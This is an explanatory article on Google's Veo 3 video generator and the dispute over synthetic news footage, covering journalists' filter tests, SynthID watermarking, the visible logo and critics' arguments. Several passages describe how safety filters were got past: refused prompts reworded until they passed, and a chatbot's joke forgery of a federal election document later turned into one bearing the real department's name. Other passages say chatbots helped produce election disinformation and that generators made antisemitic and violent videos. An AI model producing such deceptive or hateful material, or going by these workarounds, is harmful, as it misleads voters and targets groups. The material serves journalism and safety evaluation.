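# Google's Veo 3 and the 2025 dispute over fake news footage

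## What Veo 3 was and what reporters made with it

Veo 3 was a video-generation model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google released it on 20 May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference. A user typed a prompt describing a scene, sometimes added a picture to start from, and received a clip a few minutes later. Google specified the clips as eight seconds long at 720p, with sound, which was the new feature. In Google's launch announcement, *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*, Collins (2025) promised traffic noise, birdsong and dialogue between characters, with lips that moved in time with the words.

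Clips spread online within the first week, including one of a standup comedian telling a joke and another of a musical number about garlic bread. The technology analyst Carmi Levy told CTV News that the usual signs of AI video were "nowhere on display". Axios' *Google's new AI video tool floods internet with real-looking clips* (2025) described dismay among people who make video for a living. Reporters tested whether a subscriber with no special skill could make footage that would pass for news. Over the next five weeks they made footage of riots, ballot shredding and missile strikes that had never happened, and a dispute began over whether Google had released the model with adequate safeguards.

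Speech made that question more pressing than it was for silent video. A silent clip of a burning building needs a caption to tell viewers where and when the fire happened. Once a model can also generate speech, an anchor or witness in the clip can state the false claim, so anyone who shares the clip also shares the claim.

Much of the coverage called the results deepfakes, a word with two senses. Strictly, a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates an identifiable real person, such as a video of a senator giving a speech the senator never gave. Many reporters in 2025 used the word more loosely for any realistic synthetic footage, meaning video that is generated entirely by a model and shows an event that never took place. The headline of TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) uses the loose sense, since a riot is an event and not a person. Ten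 days earlier, Allison Johnson (2025) had used the strict sense in *Google's Veo 3 AI video generator is a slop monger's dream*, a hands-on test for the technology site The Verge, when she wrote that Veo 3 did not seem like "a ready-made deepfake machine". The two claims are compatible because they use different senses of the word. The strict sense is more useful here because Google's safety filters, which block prompts and finished clips that break the company's rules, treated real people and invented events very differently.

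### Who could use it, and at what price

Published accounts of the price disagree, mostly because Google changed the terms every week or two. On 20 May, Veo 3 was available only to US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a new top-tier plan, and to business customers through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, or in Flow, its filmmaking tool. *Introducing Google AI Ultra* (Ben-Yair, 2025) listed the plan at $249.99 a month, with half off the first three months for new subscribers. The cheaper AI Pro plan, listed at $19.99 a month in Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, included only the older Veo 2.

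That arrangement lasted about 100 hours. Google then opened Veo 3 to 71 more countries, none of them in the EU, and gave AI Pro subscribers ten trial clips that did not renew, according to The Decoder's *Google expands access to Veo 3, its viral new video model*. On 30 May, the UK joined, bringing the total to 73 countries, and the trial clips reached the mobile app, according to Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025). That same day, Google began putting a visible watermark on most clips. By 9 June, AI Pro subscribers were getting three clips a day, made with a version that ran twice as fast at the same resolution, as Li (2025) reported in *Gemini app Pro subscribers now get three 'Veo 3 Fast' videos*. On 2 July, Google expanded access to 159 countries, adding India, Indonesia and all of Europe, among others, according to 9to5Google's *Google brings Veo 3 to all Gemini app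 'Pro' subscribers worldwide* (2025).

On 3 June, TIME gave the price as $249 a month, which was correct for full access, though by then someone paying $19.99 could make ten clips. Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, called the tool free on 26 June, but it was not free for most people. The nearest thing to free access in Google's announcements was a free school year of AI Pro for university students in the United States, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia. Indonesia did not get Veo 3 until July.

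The price per clip is a better guide than the price of a plan to who could afford to make fake news footage. Flow charged in credits. At the rates Li listed in June, an AI Pro subscriber's monthly credits bought up to 50 clips from the fast version, at about 40 cents each. An Ultra subscriber's bought up to 125 clips at the highest quality, at about $2 each.

### The tests

Johnson published first, on 24 May, when an Ultra subscription was still the main way to get access to Veo 3. She made about a dozen clips in 24 hours, using ordinary prompts and without trying to trick the filters. One showed Seattle's Space Needle tower on fire, and another showed a news anchor reporting the fire. For a third, she uploaded her own photograph of Mount Rainier, the volcano near the city, and got back a video of it erupting with smoke and lava. She thought someone who paired the eruption with an anchor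 announcing it could "seed some mischief real easily".

In two of her clips, Veo 3 added dialogue she had not written. She asked for a scene of police around a body in a street, and in the finished clip an officer says that they need to clear the street. Her prompt for two cartoon cats also produced unscripted lines. Someone making false footage would therefore not have to script it, though they might get words they did not want.

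Johnson came away less worried than she had been at the start. Veo 3 had trouble with precise instructions. When she asked for a pair of giant boots to walk out of a photograph, one boot stomped across the pavement. Vaguer prompts worked better. Clips also lost their sound when she extended them, because the longer version used Veo 2. She was more bothered by the prospect of endless cheap video for small children, which Veo 3 produced easily.

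She had borrowed the anchor idea from Alejandra Caraballo, a clinical instructor at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, who was posting her own synthetic newscasts. In one, an anchor falsely announces the death of Pete Hegseth, then the US Secretary of Defense. Johnson, who could spot the flaws in her own street scene at first glance, called this clip "incredibly convincing". A newscast may be easier to fake. An anchor sits still under flat studio light and reads to camera, so the model has less to get wrong than in a street full of moving people.

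TIME's reporters, Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo, chose scenes likely to inflame existing disputes. Their article of 3 June described synthetic footage of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple. India and Pakistan had exchanged missile and drone strikes only weeks earlier. Other clips showed an election worker shredding ballots, Palestinians in Gaza gratefully accepting American aid, and Chinese researchers handling a bat in a laboratory, alluding to the claim that COVID-19 escaped from a lab.

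Their most pointed clip reworked a real event. On 26 May a driver had ploughed into a crowd at Liverpool football club's victory parade. Police announced within hours that the man they had arrested was white and British, because in 2024 a false rumour about the identity of a killer in nearby Southport had helped fuel riots across England. The TIME reporters had Veo 3 make a similar scene, with police around a crashed car and a Black man getting out of the driver's seat. This could be harder to debunk than an invented riot, because only the driver was false and a viewer who looked the story up would have found the crash, the city and the arrest confirmed.

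Al Jazeera ran a similar test three weeks later. Its article came out two days after the ceasefire that ended twelve days of war between Israel and Iran. The clips included strikes on Tel Aviv and Tehran, both of which had just been through real ones. The network also made a "paid protester", a stock figure in claims that demonstrations are staged, and newscasts with the logos of real networks and voices like those of CNN anchors. Those voices come closer to a deepfake in the strict sense than anything else in the reporters' clips, because they resemble identifiable people, while the logos only borrow an institution's standing.

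Henk van Ess, a Dutch investigative journalist who trains reporters in online research, put together a fake local scandal in 28 minutes. A reporter would need longer than that to make the first few calls about it. National stories attract fact-checkers, and CNN can deny within the hour that it ran a report, but a small town may have no newsroom nearby to look into a scandal.

### What the filters blocked and what they let through

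The reporters also ran into refusals. The table sets these beside the clips they obtained, grouped by subject.

| Subject | Blocked | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures on screen | Donald Trump; Elon Musk; Joe Biden tripping and falling; Anthony Fauci, formerly the US government's leading infectious-disease expert, calling COVID a hoax | Newscasts with voices like those of CNN anchors (Al Jazeera) |
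| An anchor announcing an official's death | The assassination of the president (Johnson) | The death of Pete Hegseth (Caraballo) |
| People without a famous name | The tester's own photographs, with scripted dialogue; an unnamed technology boss laughing under a rain of dollar bills (Johnson) | A "paid protester" (Al Jazeera); a false driver under arrest in Liverpool (TIME) |
| Disasters | A fictional hurricane | The Space Needle on fire; Mount Rainier erupting (Johnson) |
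| Elections and unrest | – | Ballot shredding; a crowd burning a temple (TIME) |
| War | – | Strikes on Tel Aviv and Tehran (Al Jazeera); aid scenes in Gaza (TIME) |
| Local politics | – | A fake scandal (van Ess) |

The filters mostly protected named people but mostly allowed invented events. In the two COVID prompts, for example, they blocked a video of Fauci calling the disease a hoax but allowed one of anonymous scientists with a bat, which hints at a cover-up just as well. This may be because a company can list the names of presidents and billionaires and compare faces against photographs, but can't list every event that hasn't happened. A film director and a propagandist could also write the same prompt for a burning temple.

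The pattern has exceptions among both invented events and named people. The filters blocked a hurricane but allowed a volcanic eruption and a fire in a well-known building, and it is hard to think of a rule that would explain the difference. A false eruption near Seattle could cause at least as much panic as a false storm. An anchor could report the death of the defence secretary but not the killing of the president. Perhaps the filters reacted to the word "assassination" or to the office, or checked who appeared on screen more closely than whom the anchor talked about. Johnson's technology boss is odd in the opposite way, because she described a type, down to the T-shirt and chain, without giving a name.

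These results also date from a few weeks in mid-2025. On 9 June Li reported that Google was planning "fewer blocks" in the Gemini app and Flow, so Johnson in May and Al Jazeera in late June may have faced different filters. Later that year Columbia Journalism Review wrote that AI companies were "quietly abandoning" their limits on images and video in general, including those on public figures.

### How much weight the tests can bear

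All of these were demonstrations in which reporters picked a handful of scenes, tried them and described the results. One clip of each kind is enough to show that an ordinary subscriber could make such footage. Nobody published a success rate, so the demonstrations don't show how often the filters worked.

In October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested Sora 2, OpenAI's rival video model, for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They took the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, after setting aside six about named public officials, and reworded a prompt up to twice if the model refused it. Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 on the first attempt and five after rewording. NewsGuard later recorded 30 out of 30 for Nano Banana Pro, a Google model that makes still images, but neither result measures how often Veo 3 would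 comply. The need for rewording does affect how to read the table above. If Veo 3's filters were similarly sensitive to phrasing, a single blocked hurricane prompt is weak evidence that Google had a rule about hurricanes, and a single success is weak evidence that it didn't.

The clips had visible faults, and TIME acknowledged errors in its own footage. In the street scene that Johnson made, the sheet over the body was too clean, the officers moved about with no purpose, and the one who spoke did not move her lips, although Google had advertised the model's lip-syncing. Levy's remark that the usual signs were missing was about clips that had gone viral, and people tend to share the best ones. Still, Johnson knew the clip was generated and had time to examine it, unlike someone who sees eight seconds of video on a phone during a real emergency.

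None of the reporters showed their clips to viewers to test whether such a person would be fooled. A later study, *Synthetic Realities* (2026), had 87 people judge whether 36 short videos were real. Half were real and half came from three generators, including Veo 3. People were right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a poor score, but the videos showed historical scenes, film and nature, not news, and the average covers all three generators and the real footage.

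*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) is closer to the subject of fake news footage, but the models it tested are less similar to Veo 3. Its twenty reviewers watched real and generated footage of crises and could answer "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They recognised 52.9% of the clips from closed commercial models as generated, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, one of the newer models. They also mistook 22.8% of the real crisis videos for fakes. The reviewers knew that some of the footage was generated. People shown a fake missile strike would not know this, so ordinary viewers would probably miss a larger share of clips of that quality.

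## Google's position: filters, testing and two kinds of watermark

Google released Veo 3 expecting that some people would misuse it. *Veo*, Google's technical report on the model, lists disinformation first among deliberate misuses, followed by fraud and hate content. To justify the release, Google pointed first to the model's uses: a director can try out a shot before paying to film it, a teacher can adapt a lesson to one class, and a robotics laboratory can generate footage to train on. Google set up several layers of protection against misuse, from the training data to marks on the finished clip, and did not present any of them as enough alone. In the *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), a summary published three days after the release, the company wrote that SynthID, its invisible watermark, could mitigate deepfakes "in part".

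A model that refused every request would break none of Google's rules but would be useless, so the developers aimed to "maximize adherence to a user's request", according to Google's technical report. On this view, each extra refusal denies some filmmaker a legitimate shot. The report gives the example of a user who innocently asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore, which Google classed as a failure of the model. By the same measure, a believable video of a riot without gore would count as a success, whatever the user intended to do with it.

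### The layers before a clip exists

Google's first safeguard was to filter the training data. It removed unsafe captions and personal information, screened the videos for safety and quality, and dropped near-duplicates so that the model would be less likely to reproduce particular footage. Such filtering can keep a model from learning what abuse imagery looks like, but it probably does little to prevent fake news footage, because a model can learn what burning buildings, police lines and studio anchors look like from ordinary video.

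During development, Google ran automated checks with a classifier that assessed the prompt and the video together, since harmless words and a harmless clip can combine into something hateful. Google's example is the word "pig" paired with a video of someone from a marginalised group. The test prompts at this stage targeted violence, hate and sexual content. Tests for misinformation and deepfakes came later, when a separate team ran what Google calls assurance evaluations, using prompts that it kept from the developers. Google also did red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, the laboratory's governance body, then reviewed the results and decided whether to release the model.

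Google wrote that it had identified policy violations in testing and had fixed "specific issues" before launch. It did not publish how many misinformation prompts the testers tried, how many produced a video, or which issues it fixed. It gave more detail about bias, describing a test of 140 professions with 16 videos each and reporting that the people in them skewed towards lighter skin when the prompt did not specify race. Without similar detail about misinformation, an outsider can't tell whether TIME's ballot-shredding clip got past a filter or was something Google had decided to allow.

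The next layer was the filters in the Gemini app and Flow, backed by a usage policy. In June 2025, Google warned in its *Flow Help Centre* that "certain queries might not be generated" and invited users to report unexpected blocks, which fits the "fewer blocks" that Li reported that month. The policy barred users from "knowingly" generating harmful, illegal or inappropriate content. Because the rule concerns what users know, it can cover a propagandist whose prompt is identical to a director's. But Google can enforce it only after somebody has noticed the clip and connected it to an account, and by then the clip may already have misled viewers.

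### TIME's reading of the technical report

TIME's reporters thought Google had played down the risk of misinformation in the technical report. They quoted its remarks that Veo 3 is prone to "small hallucinations", which give its videos away as fake, and that it tends to produce "cinematic footage" with frequent cuts and dramatic angles. Both remarks seem complacent given that Veo 3 can make convincing footage of a riot.

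But Google made both remarks in a passage about self-replication (an AI system spreading copies of itself), tool use and cybersecurity, not false news. The testers had asked whether Veo 3 could produce tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills, viral videos to raise money, or training data for harmful robots. They found little evidence of risk in those areas and gave the two remarks as their reasons.

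TIME is still partly right. The remark about hallucinations describes the model's output in general, and if small faults did mark the videos "as clearly fake", they would do so in a video of a riot as much as in a tutorial. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the model card, in which Google advertised that Veo 3 could "convincingly simulate real-world physics".

A different passage would have served TIME better. Google's weapons tests covered videos of radiological, explosive and missile attacks that circulate as "real events" and could cause panic, which is very close to what Al Jazeera made. Google concluded that Veo 3 drew blasts, missiles and interceptions inaccurately, and that it lacked the technical accuracy to give "bad actors" real help. That standard makes much less sense for a fake air strike than for other items in the same tests, such as labelled cross-sections of weapons,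 where a mistake makes the video useless. Few people who see a flash over Tel Aviv on their phones know what shape the blast should have, and Google reported no test of whether such people would be fooled.

Google was more open about deepfakes in the strict sense. It said Veo 3 could produce "quite good deep-fakes" from a photograph, though dedicated tools made better ones and allowed more control, particularly over speech. One reason for the weakness in speech may be that, according to the Flow help page in June 2025, clips that started from a picture had background noise but no talking. Google told users "we're working on it", so part of its reassurance depended on the lack of a feature it intended to add.

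### How SynthID marks a clip

Google's filters cannot act on a clip once it has left Google's products, so Google's case then depends on watermarks. The fullest public account of the method is *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepMind researchers. It describes the system for still images, which Google also uses on video frames.

Two neural networks do the work. An encoder takes a finished picture and alters its pixels slightly, in a pattern that depends on the picture. A decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which is high if it finds the pattern. DeepMind trained the two together. Call the original picture *x*, the encoder *f* and the decoder *g*. The encoder turns *x* into the marked picture *f(x)*. The training procedure then applies a random everyday alteration *τ*, such as a crop, a rotation or compression, and the decoder has to answer "marked"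 for *τ(f(x))* and "unmarked" for *τ(x)*. Training reduces the wrong answers subject to one constraint:

*d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε*

Here *d* measures how different two pictures look to a person, and *ε* is a limit small enough that the change stays invisible. This constraint makes the problem hard because a stronger pattern would survive heavier alteration, but people would start to see it.

The encoder works on finished output and does not depend on the model that produced it, so Google can reuse the same scheme across video models. The pattern can also hold a short coded message, called the payload, which can be used to distinguish one company's output from another's. The version Google offers to partners holds a 136-bit payload.

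Gowal and colleagues interpret the decoder's score by comparing it with scores from sets of marked and unmarked pictures. A picture counts as marked if its score would be very unusual for an unmarked picture, and as unmarked if its score would be very unusual for a marked one. For scores in between, the system can return no result. The researchers tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, at a threshold that wrongly flags about one unmarked picture in a thousand. It detected 99.98% of the marks, and 98.06% under the harshest combinations of alterations.

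Those figures are excellent, but they are for still images. Shared clips have often been compressed several times, and the paper gives no detection rates for video. Results outside the laboratory have been less consistent. In a survey of detection tools, the European Broadcasting Union (2026) reported that SynthID's detector had missed a Google-made image when someone photographed it on a screen. It also noted that people circulate tools that supposedly remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and aim instead to make removal difficult and expensive.

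C2PA metadata, the other invisible layer, is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. It can hold more information than a watermark and can help confirm real footage as well as identify synthetic footage. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, a May 2026 post, described Pixel phones that sign pictures as they take them. Because the record is separate from the picture itself, software often strips it by accident, and anyone can delete it on purpose. Google's model card and Flow help page for Veo 3 mentioned SynthID but not C2PA metadata. By August 2026 nearly 40 Google products supported the standard, according to *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026), which announced free software for checking the records.

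### What a SynthID result means

When Veo 3 came out, hardly anyone outside Google could read the invisible mark. Kohli (2025) announced a checking tool in *SynthID Detector* on the day of the release, but only early testers could use it. Google later built the check into the Gemini app, first for images and then for video. A user uploads a clip of up to 90 seconds and 100 MB and asks whether Google's AI made it. Gemini scans the sound and the picture separately and reports on each by segment. Google's example was a file with SynthID in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals.

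That example shows why a positive result needs careful interpretation. Genuine footage of a street with ten seconds of generated sound laid over it would test positive, and so would a real picture retouched with Google's AI. A positive result shows that somebody used Google's tools on at least part of the file. Gowal and colleagues also list forgery as a threat, in which an attacker adds the watermark to material that no Google model produced. A government embarrassed by real footage would have a motive to try this.

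By May 2026, OpenAI, the South Korean company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs were also adopting Google's SynthID watermark. According to the EBU, Google's and OpenAI's checkers each still recognise only their own company's output. This is presumably because they read the watermark's payload as well as detecting the watermark itself.

A viewer learns less from a negative result. Suppose that 100 real and 100 fake clips are circulating, and that Google's tools made 40 of the fakes. A perfect detector would flag those 40 and return a clean result for the other 160, of which 60, or 37.5%, are fake. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a given clip is fake from 50% to 37.5%, which is useful but not enough to call the clip real. These numbers are invented, and in practice a clean result could be even weaker evidence, since a forger who has heard of SynthID can pick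 a model that doesn't use it.

The check also depends on somebody thinking to run it, which viewers seem to do rarely. In its May 2026 post, Google wrote that it had marked over 100 billion images and videos and that people had used the checks in Gemini 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items. The comparison is rough because the totals cover different periods and people also upload files that Google never marked.

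### The visible watermark, from default to option

A visible watermark can inform viewers who don't check whether a video is AI-generated. Veo 3 launched without one. On 30 May 2025, ten days after the release, Google announced a visible watermark as "an additional step" on top of SynthID. It would appear on all videos except those that Ultra subscribers made in Flow. Business Today (2025) described it as a subtle mark in the lower right corner.

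According to TIME, Google promised the logo after the magazine's reporters had asked the company about Veo 3. The inquiry may well have sped up the decision, but the timing doesn't prove that it was the cause. By 30 May, Veo clips had also been going viral for more than a week, and Google was opening the model to many more people.

The exemption for Ultra follows from the idea of Veo 3 as a tool for filmmakers, who can hardly use shots with a logo in them. Visible marks can also spoil later work. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, Lashari complained about the star that Google stamped on images from Nano Banana Pro. When Flow turned such an image into video, it treated the star as an object in the scene, and the star moved or warped from frame to frame. But the exemption also let the subscribers with the most access to Veo 3 make clips with no visible sign of their origin.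 Google later advertised this as a feature of the plan, and in March 2026 Ultra users protested that the Veo logo had started to appear on their videos (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

Google had meanwhile replaced Veo 3. Veo 3.1 was out by 20 October 2025, when PolitiFact consulted it for *No Kings AI video UK protest* (2025). By the summer of 2026, the Gemini app was making video with a newer model, Gemini Omni. That August, Google introduced Omni 1.1 Flash, which could extend a scene and upscale it to 4K, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026).

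On 14 August 2026 Google made the visible watermark optional. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*, users of Gemini and Flow could now switch it off on new videos, images and music, while SynthID and C2PA metadata would stay in every file. Google announced the change on X, in posts from the Gemini account and from Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the Gemini app, but left it out of its roundup of the month's news. Woodward's post began "Papercut fixed" (a papercut is a small annoyance in a product), and he described the change as a balance "between creative control and safety".

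Others gave further reasons. ChatGPT put no visible mark on its images, as TechRadar (2026) pointed out, so Google was only matching a rival. Many users were already cropping or editing the mark out, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images*. DeepMind's own researchers had called visible watermarks "ineffective in the age of deep learning", since software can now erase them. A logo is also poor evidence that Veo made a video, because anyone can paste one onto other footage, as the fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2025) noted.

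These are good arguments against treating the logo as proof, but weaker ones for letting people turn it off. Someone determined to deceive could always remove the logo, but a person who makes a clip as a joke may not bother, so the logo would still be there for viewers who don't know the clip is a joke. Without it, those viewers have to suspect the clip first and then upload it somewhere to check it.

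Woodward made an exception for countries where the law requires a visible mark. Google did not list them when it announced the setting, but its help page for Flow already named India, South Korea and Vietnam as countries where the mark was automatic. None of these is in the European Union, where AI-generated content has needed a label since 2 August 2026, according to the EBU. If Google offers the setting there, it presumably believes that marks only software can read satisfy the law.

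## The critics' position: released too soon, filtered unevenly, marked too faintly

Much of the published criticism of Veo 3 dates from June 2025, when reporters at TIME, Al Jazeera and Mashable asked outside experts about the model. The experts were reacting to a few striking clips, and nobody had yet tested Veo 3 systematically. Two of the sharpest critics, Joshua McKenty and Ben Colman, run companies that sell deepfake detection. They probably see more fakes than most people do, but they also stand to gain customers when the public distrusts Google's safeguards.

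### Released too soon

In Al Jazeera's *Google’s AI video tool amplifies fears of an increase in misinformation*, experts said Google had released the model before its watermarks were fully in place, and some thought this reckless. McKenty, the chief executive of Polyguard, said Google had rushed because it was lagging behind OpenAI and Microsoft, "like the third horse in a two-horse race". Sukrit Venkatagiri, a computer scientist at Swarthmore College, said that a company that doesn't build generative AI looks as if it is falling behind and its share price suffers, so the whole industry puts profit, or the promise of it, ahead of safety.

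Google did not respond to the claim about competition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declined an interview, and Al Jazeera quoted his 2023 advice to the industry: "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things."

McKenty offered no inside knowledge of Google's decision. The release coincided with I/O, Google's annual conference, so the company may have had a reason not to wait. But it might have chosen the same day if it was satisfied with its safety tests.

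The claim about the order of events is easier to check, and it is partly right. Google put the model on sale before the public had a way to check videos for SynthID. A Google spokesperson answered that all content made with Google's AI carries SynthID and that Veo videos also have a visible watermark. Both statements were true by late June, but on 20 May only SynthID was in place. When Google added the visible watermark ten days later, Josh Woodward called it "a first step" while the company worked to open its SynthID Detector to more people.

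The effect of the delay is less clear. Clips from the first ten days never received a logo, but they do carry SynthID, so people could test them once Google opened a checking tool. That helps a historian more than someone who sees a false report during an emergency. Al Jazeera's own fake missile strikes are a poor example of the harm from releasing Veo 3 too soon, because the network published them nearly four weeks after the logo arrived, and waiting for the logo would not have prevented them.

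### Filtered unevenly

Julia Smakman, a researcher at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told TIME that "safety classifiers", the software behind the filters, were proving insufficient to stop harmful images and videos. Google could reply that its filters had refused many of the magazine's requests, especially ones about migrants or violence.

The reason given for one of those refusals makes the inconsistency look worse. When TIME asked for a video of a fictional hurricane, it was told that such a video "could be misinterpreted as real and cause unnecessary panic or confusion". That reason applies at least as well to a video of a bombing in Tel Aviv, which Al Jazeera obtained with a one-line prompt. The stated reason may not reflect the rule that triggered the refusal, but it is the reason Google gave users, and its filters did not apply it consistently.

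Google's best defence is still that a director and a propagandist can ask for the same scene. TIME's ballot-shredding clip came back as a file titled "Election Fraud Video", so the software had identified the subject, but it could not predict what caption the user would add when posting the clip. The Liverpool clip is even harder to filter. TIME's prompt described a crashed car, police and the arrest of a man with brown skin, and that week's news made the result inflammatory. A filter would have needed information about the real crash and the rumours that police were trying to prevent.

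Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that the risks of deepfakes had been obvious for years. If the industry "can't even protect against such well-understood, obvious risks", he argued, it is not responsible enough to handle more dangerous AI. His case is stronger if the filters failed because Google could have blocked more but did not want to annoy its customers. An inability to tell a film from a hoax would reveal little about how the company would handle other dangers.

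Prompts with no plausible innocent use help to distinguish between those explanations. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four video generators between 11 August and 6 October 2025 with 50 prompts, most of which fit that description. *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reported that Veo 3, which the testers used through Gemini, refused 10 prompts and produced video for the other 40. Hedra's Character-3 refused two, OpenAI's original Sora refused none, and its successor, Sora 2, refused 30.

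In response to some crude prompts, Veo 3 generated a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood, which draws on the medieval accusation that Jews consume blood in rituals. It also generated a white man with a rifle outside a mosque who repeated words associated with the 2019 massacre in Christchurch, New Zealand. A documentary maker might conceivably want such scenes, but that is a weak reason to supply them to everybody. Google had said that its development tests targeted hate and violence, so its filters should have been strongest against these requests.

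Other prompts used misspellings or the names of obscure extremist groups, which a filter might not recognize. The ADL did not score the crude and coded prompts separately. Sora 2's result suggests that a stricter filter was feasible, but it may overstate how well OpenAI's filter works, because the ADL had shared several of the prompts with the company after testing the first Sora. The results give Leahy some support, but they don't measure how readily Veo 3 made fake news, since the prompts asked for hateful and extremist material.

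In October 2025, NewsGuard tested OpenAI's Sora 2, but no Google model, on 20 false news claims. Sora 2 refused nine of them (45%) on the first attempt. It refused 60% of the ADL's hateful prompts, but with so few prompts, the difference could be chance. When NewsGuard reworded the nine refused prompts, Sora 2 still refused four.

Those four do not follow an obvious rule either. Sora 2 refused to show the National Guard pepper-spraying left-leaning protesters but showed immigration officers detaining a toddler, and Rubinson and Chomnalez could not explain why it accepted some claims and not others. They also found that a prompt describing Ukraine's president without naming him worked on 10 October but failed on 15 and 16 October. Google was evidently not the only company with uneven filtering. Companies can also change their filters within days, which limits how long any score stays accurate.

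A third test covered famous people, the subject on which Veo 3's filters had been strictest in the reporters' trials. In October 2025 the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia Journalism School, asked six image and video generators to place 15 public figures at a protest. The Google product it tested was Gemini's image generator, not Veo. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Gemini had until recently been one of the most restrictive products in the centre's testing, but after an October update it made realistic images of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, allowed all 15 figures. Meta's product blocked only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half of the figures.

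The Tow Center's result therefore shows that Google relaxed a rule for still pictures, but not whether it did the same for video. Joanne Jang, formerly head of model behaviour at OpenAI, made a principled case for relaxing such rules, writing that employees of AI laboratories "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. That argument is strongest for satire and weakest for realistic pictures of politicians at protests they never attended.

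The most recent of these studies came from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, in August 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, described the work to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. His team asked the major chatbots how to make convincing evidence for familiar false claims about American elections, and all of them helped. Most then refused to write 100 ready-made prompts for deceptive material, but Grok wrote them. Every AI tool the team tried with those prompts produced at least "a decent number" of deceptive images or other media.

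The refusals were also easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT declined to forge a federal document about election fraud but offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". Another version of ChatGPT then removed the disclaimer and inserted the real department's name. The team also tested Gemini, but Norden gave no scores for individual tools and did not mention Veo or Gemini Omni, the model that had replaced it in the app. His account suggests that the weakness Smakman described persisted after the 2025 models, but it does not show how much of that weakness was in Google's tools. The ADL's figure is the only one of these results that applies to Veo 3.

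### Marked too faintly

The logo Google added on 30 May drew complaints within days. Mashable described it as a pale white "Veo" in the bottom right corner that its own staff took a few seconds to find, even though they were looking for it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mashable that the logo was "unlikely to be apparent to most consumers" scrolling quickly through a feed. Negar Kamali, who studies how well people detect AI images at the Kellogg School of Management, compared it with the prominent watermarks of the picture agency Getty Images. She suggested either a more noticeable mark or a note from the platform telling viewers to look for one.

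Farid and Kamali also objected that anyone could crop the mark or edit it out. TIME made the same point, and Notebookcheck, a technology site, noted that removal tools exist. Videos made in Flow by subscribers to Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, carried no visible mark.

A larger logo would be easier to notice, but people could still crop it out unless it covered so much of the frame that cropping ruined the shot. Farid said no small visible mark is "sufficient", but he thought better of SynthID, which he called "quite resilient and difficult to remove". He wanted ordinary people to be able to check for it more easily, and Google said it was already working on something similar.

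*On A.I. Video Watermarks*, a blog post, gives a commercial explanation for the small size of Google's logo. It favors a label such as "A.I. generated by Google Veo", but argues that people would be less likely to use the service if every video they posted looked like an advertisement for it, even though a company proud of its technology might be expected to advertise it. On this account, Google keeps the logo small in ordinary clips and omits it from the most expensive plans for the same reason, to keep customers content.

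The post is meant as a criticism, but it also contains the best defence of a small logo. Users who dislike a large one can switch to another generator, which may not add an invisible watermark. A small logo would then keep more synthetic footage traceable, though it is unknown how many users a large one would drive away. This argument doesn't justify exempting Google's top customers from a mark that was already so small, although professionals do need clean footage. By August 2026 the size of the logo mattered less, because users in most countries could turn it off.

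### What the critics wanted instead

The critics disagreed about the remedy. Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told TIME that companies needed to create ways to tell authentic imagery from synthetic "right now". She also saw benefits in the technology, such as letting people make their own films or rehearse stressful situations. Her remedy lets people keep using the model and gives viewers better information. It would also suit her employer, which hosts AI models for download and could lose business if governments restricted access to them.

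Nina Brown, who studies media law at Syracuse University, thought the gravest danger was the gradual loss of trust online, summed up in the question "can anybody trust what they see?" Filters can't address this worry because they can only block fakes. Better records of where footage comes from would help, since C2PA metadata can also be used to support the authenticity of real footage.

Colman, the chief executive of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, has less faith in marks that the makers of AI models attach to their own output. He told Al Jazeera that most platforms don't check these markers, that some channels strip them out and that bad actors have learned to falsify them. He said "robust solutions" already existed, but that model makers weren't offering them. Independent detection has an advantage because it looks for signs of generation in the clip itself. It doesn't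 need the cooperation of the model's maker, so it could in principle catch footage from a generator with no watermark.

His evidence was weaker than his argument. He described a synthetic video of himself, made from one photograph for a few dollars, that had fooled his own team and security experts. This shows how badly people detect fakes without help, but he gave no figures in the interview for his product's accuracy. He also warned that fake content does its damage before anyone checks the markers, but detection software has the same problem unless platforms run it on every upload.

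Smakman told TIME that, as of June 2025, the "only way" to effectively prevent such footage from being made was to restrict access to the models and pass laws requiring them to meet safety standards that meaningfully prevent misuse. The two measures depend on each other, because one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals keep selling. Google instead expanded access, opening Veo 3 to 159 countries within a month.

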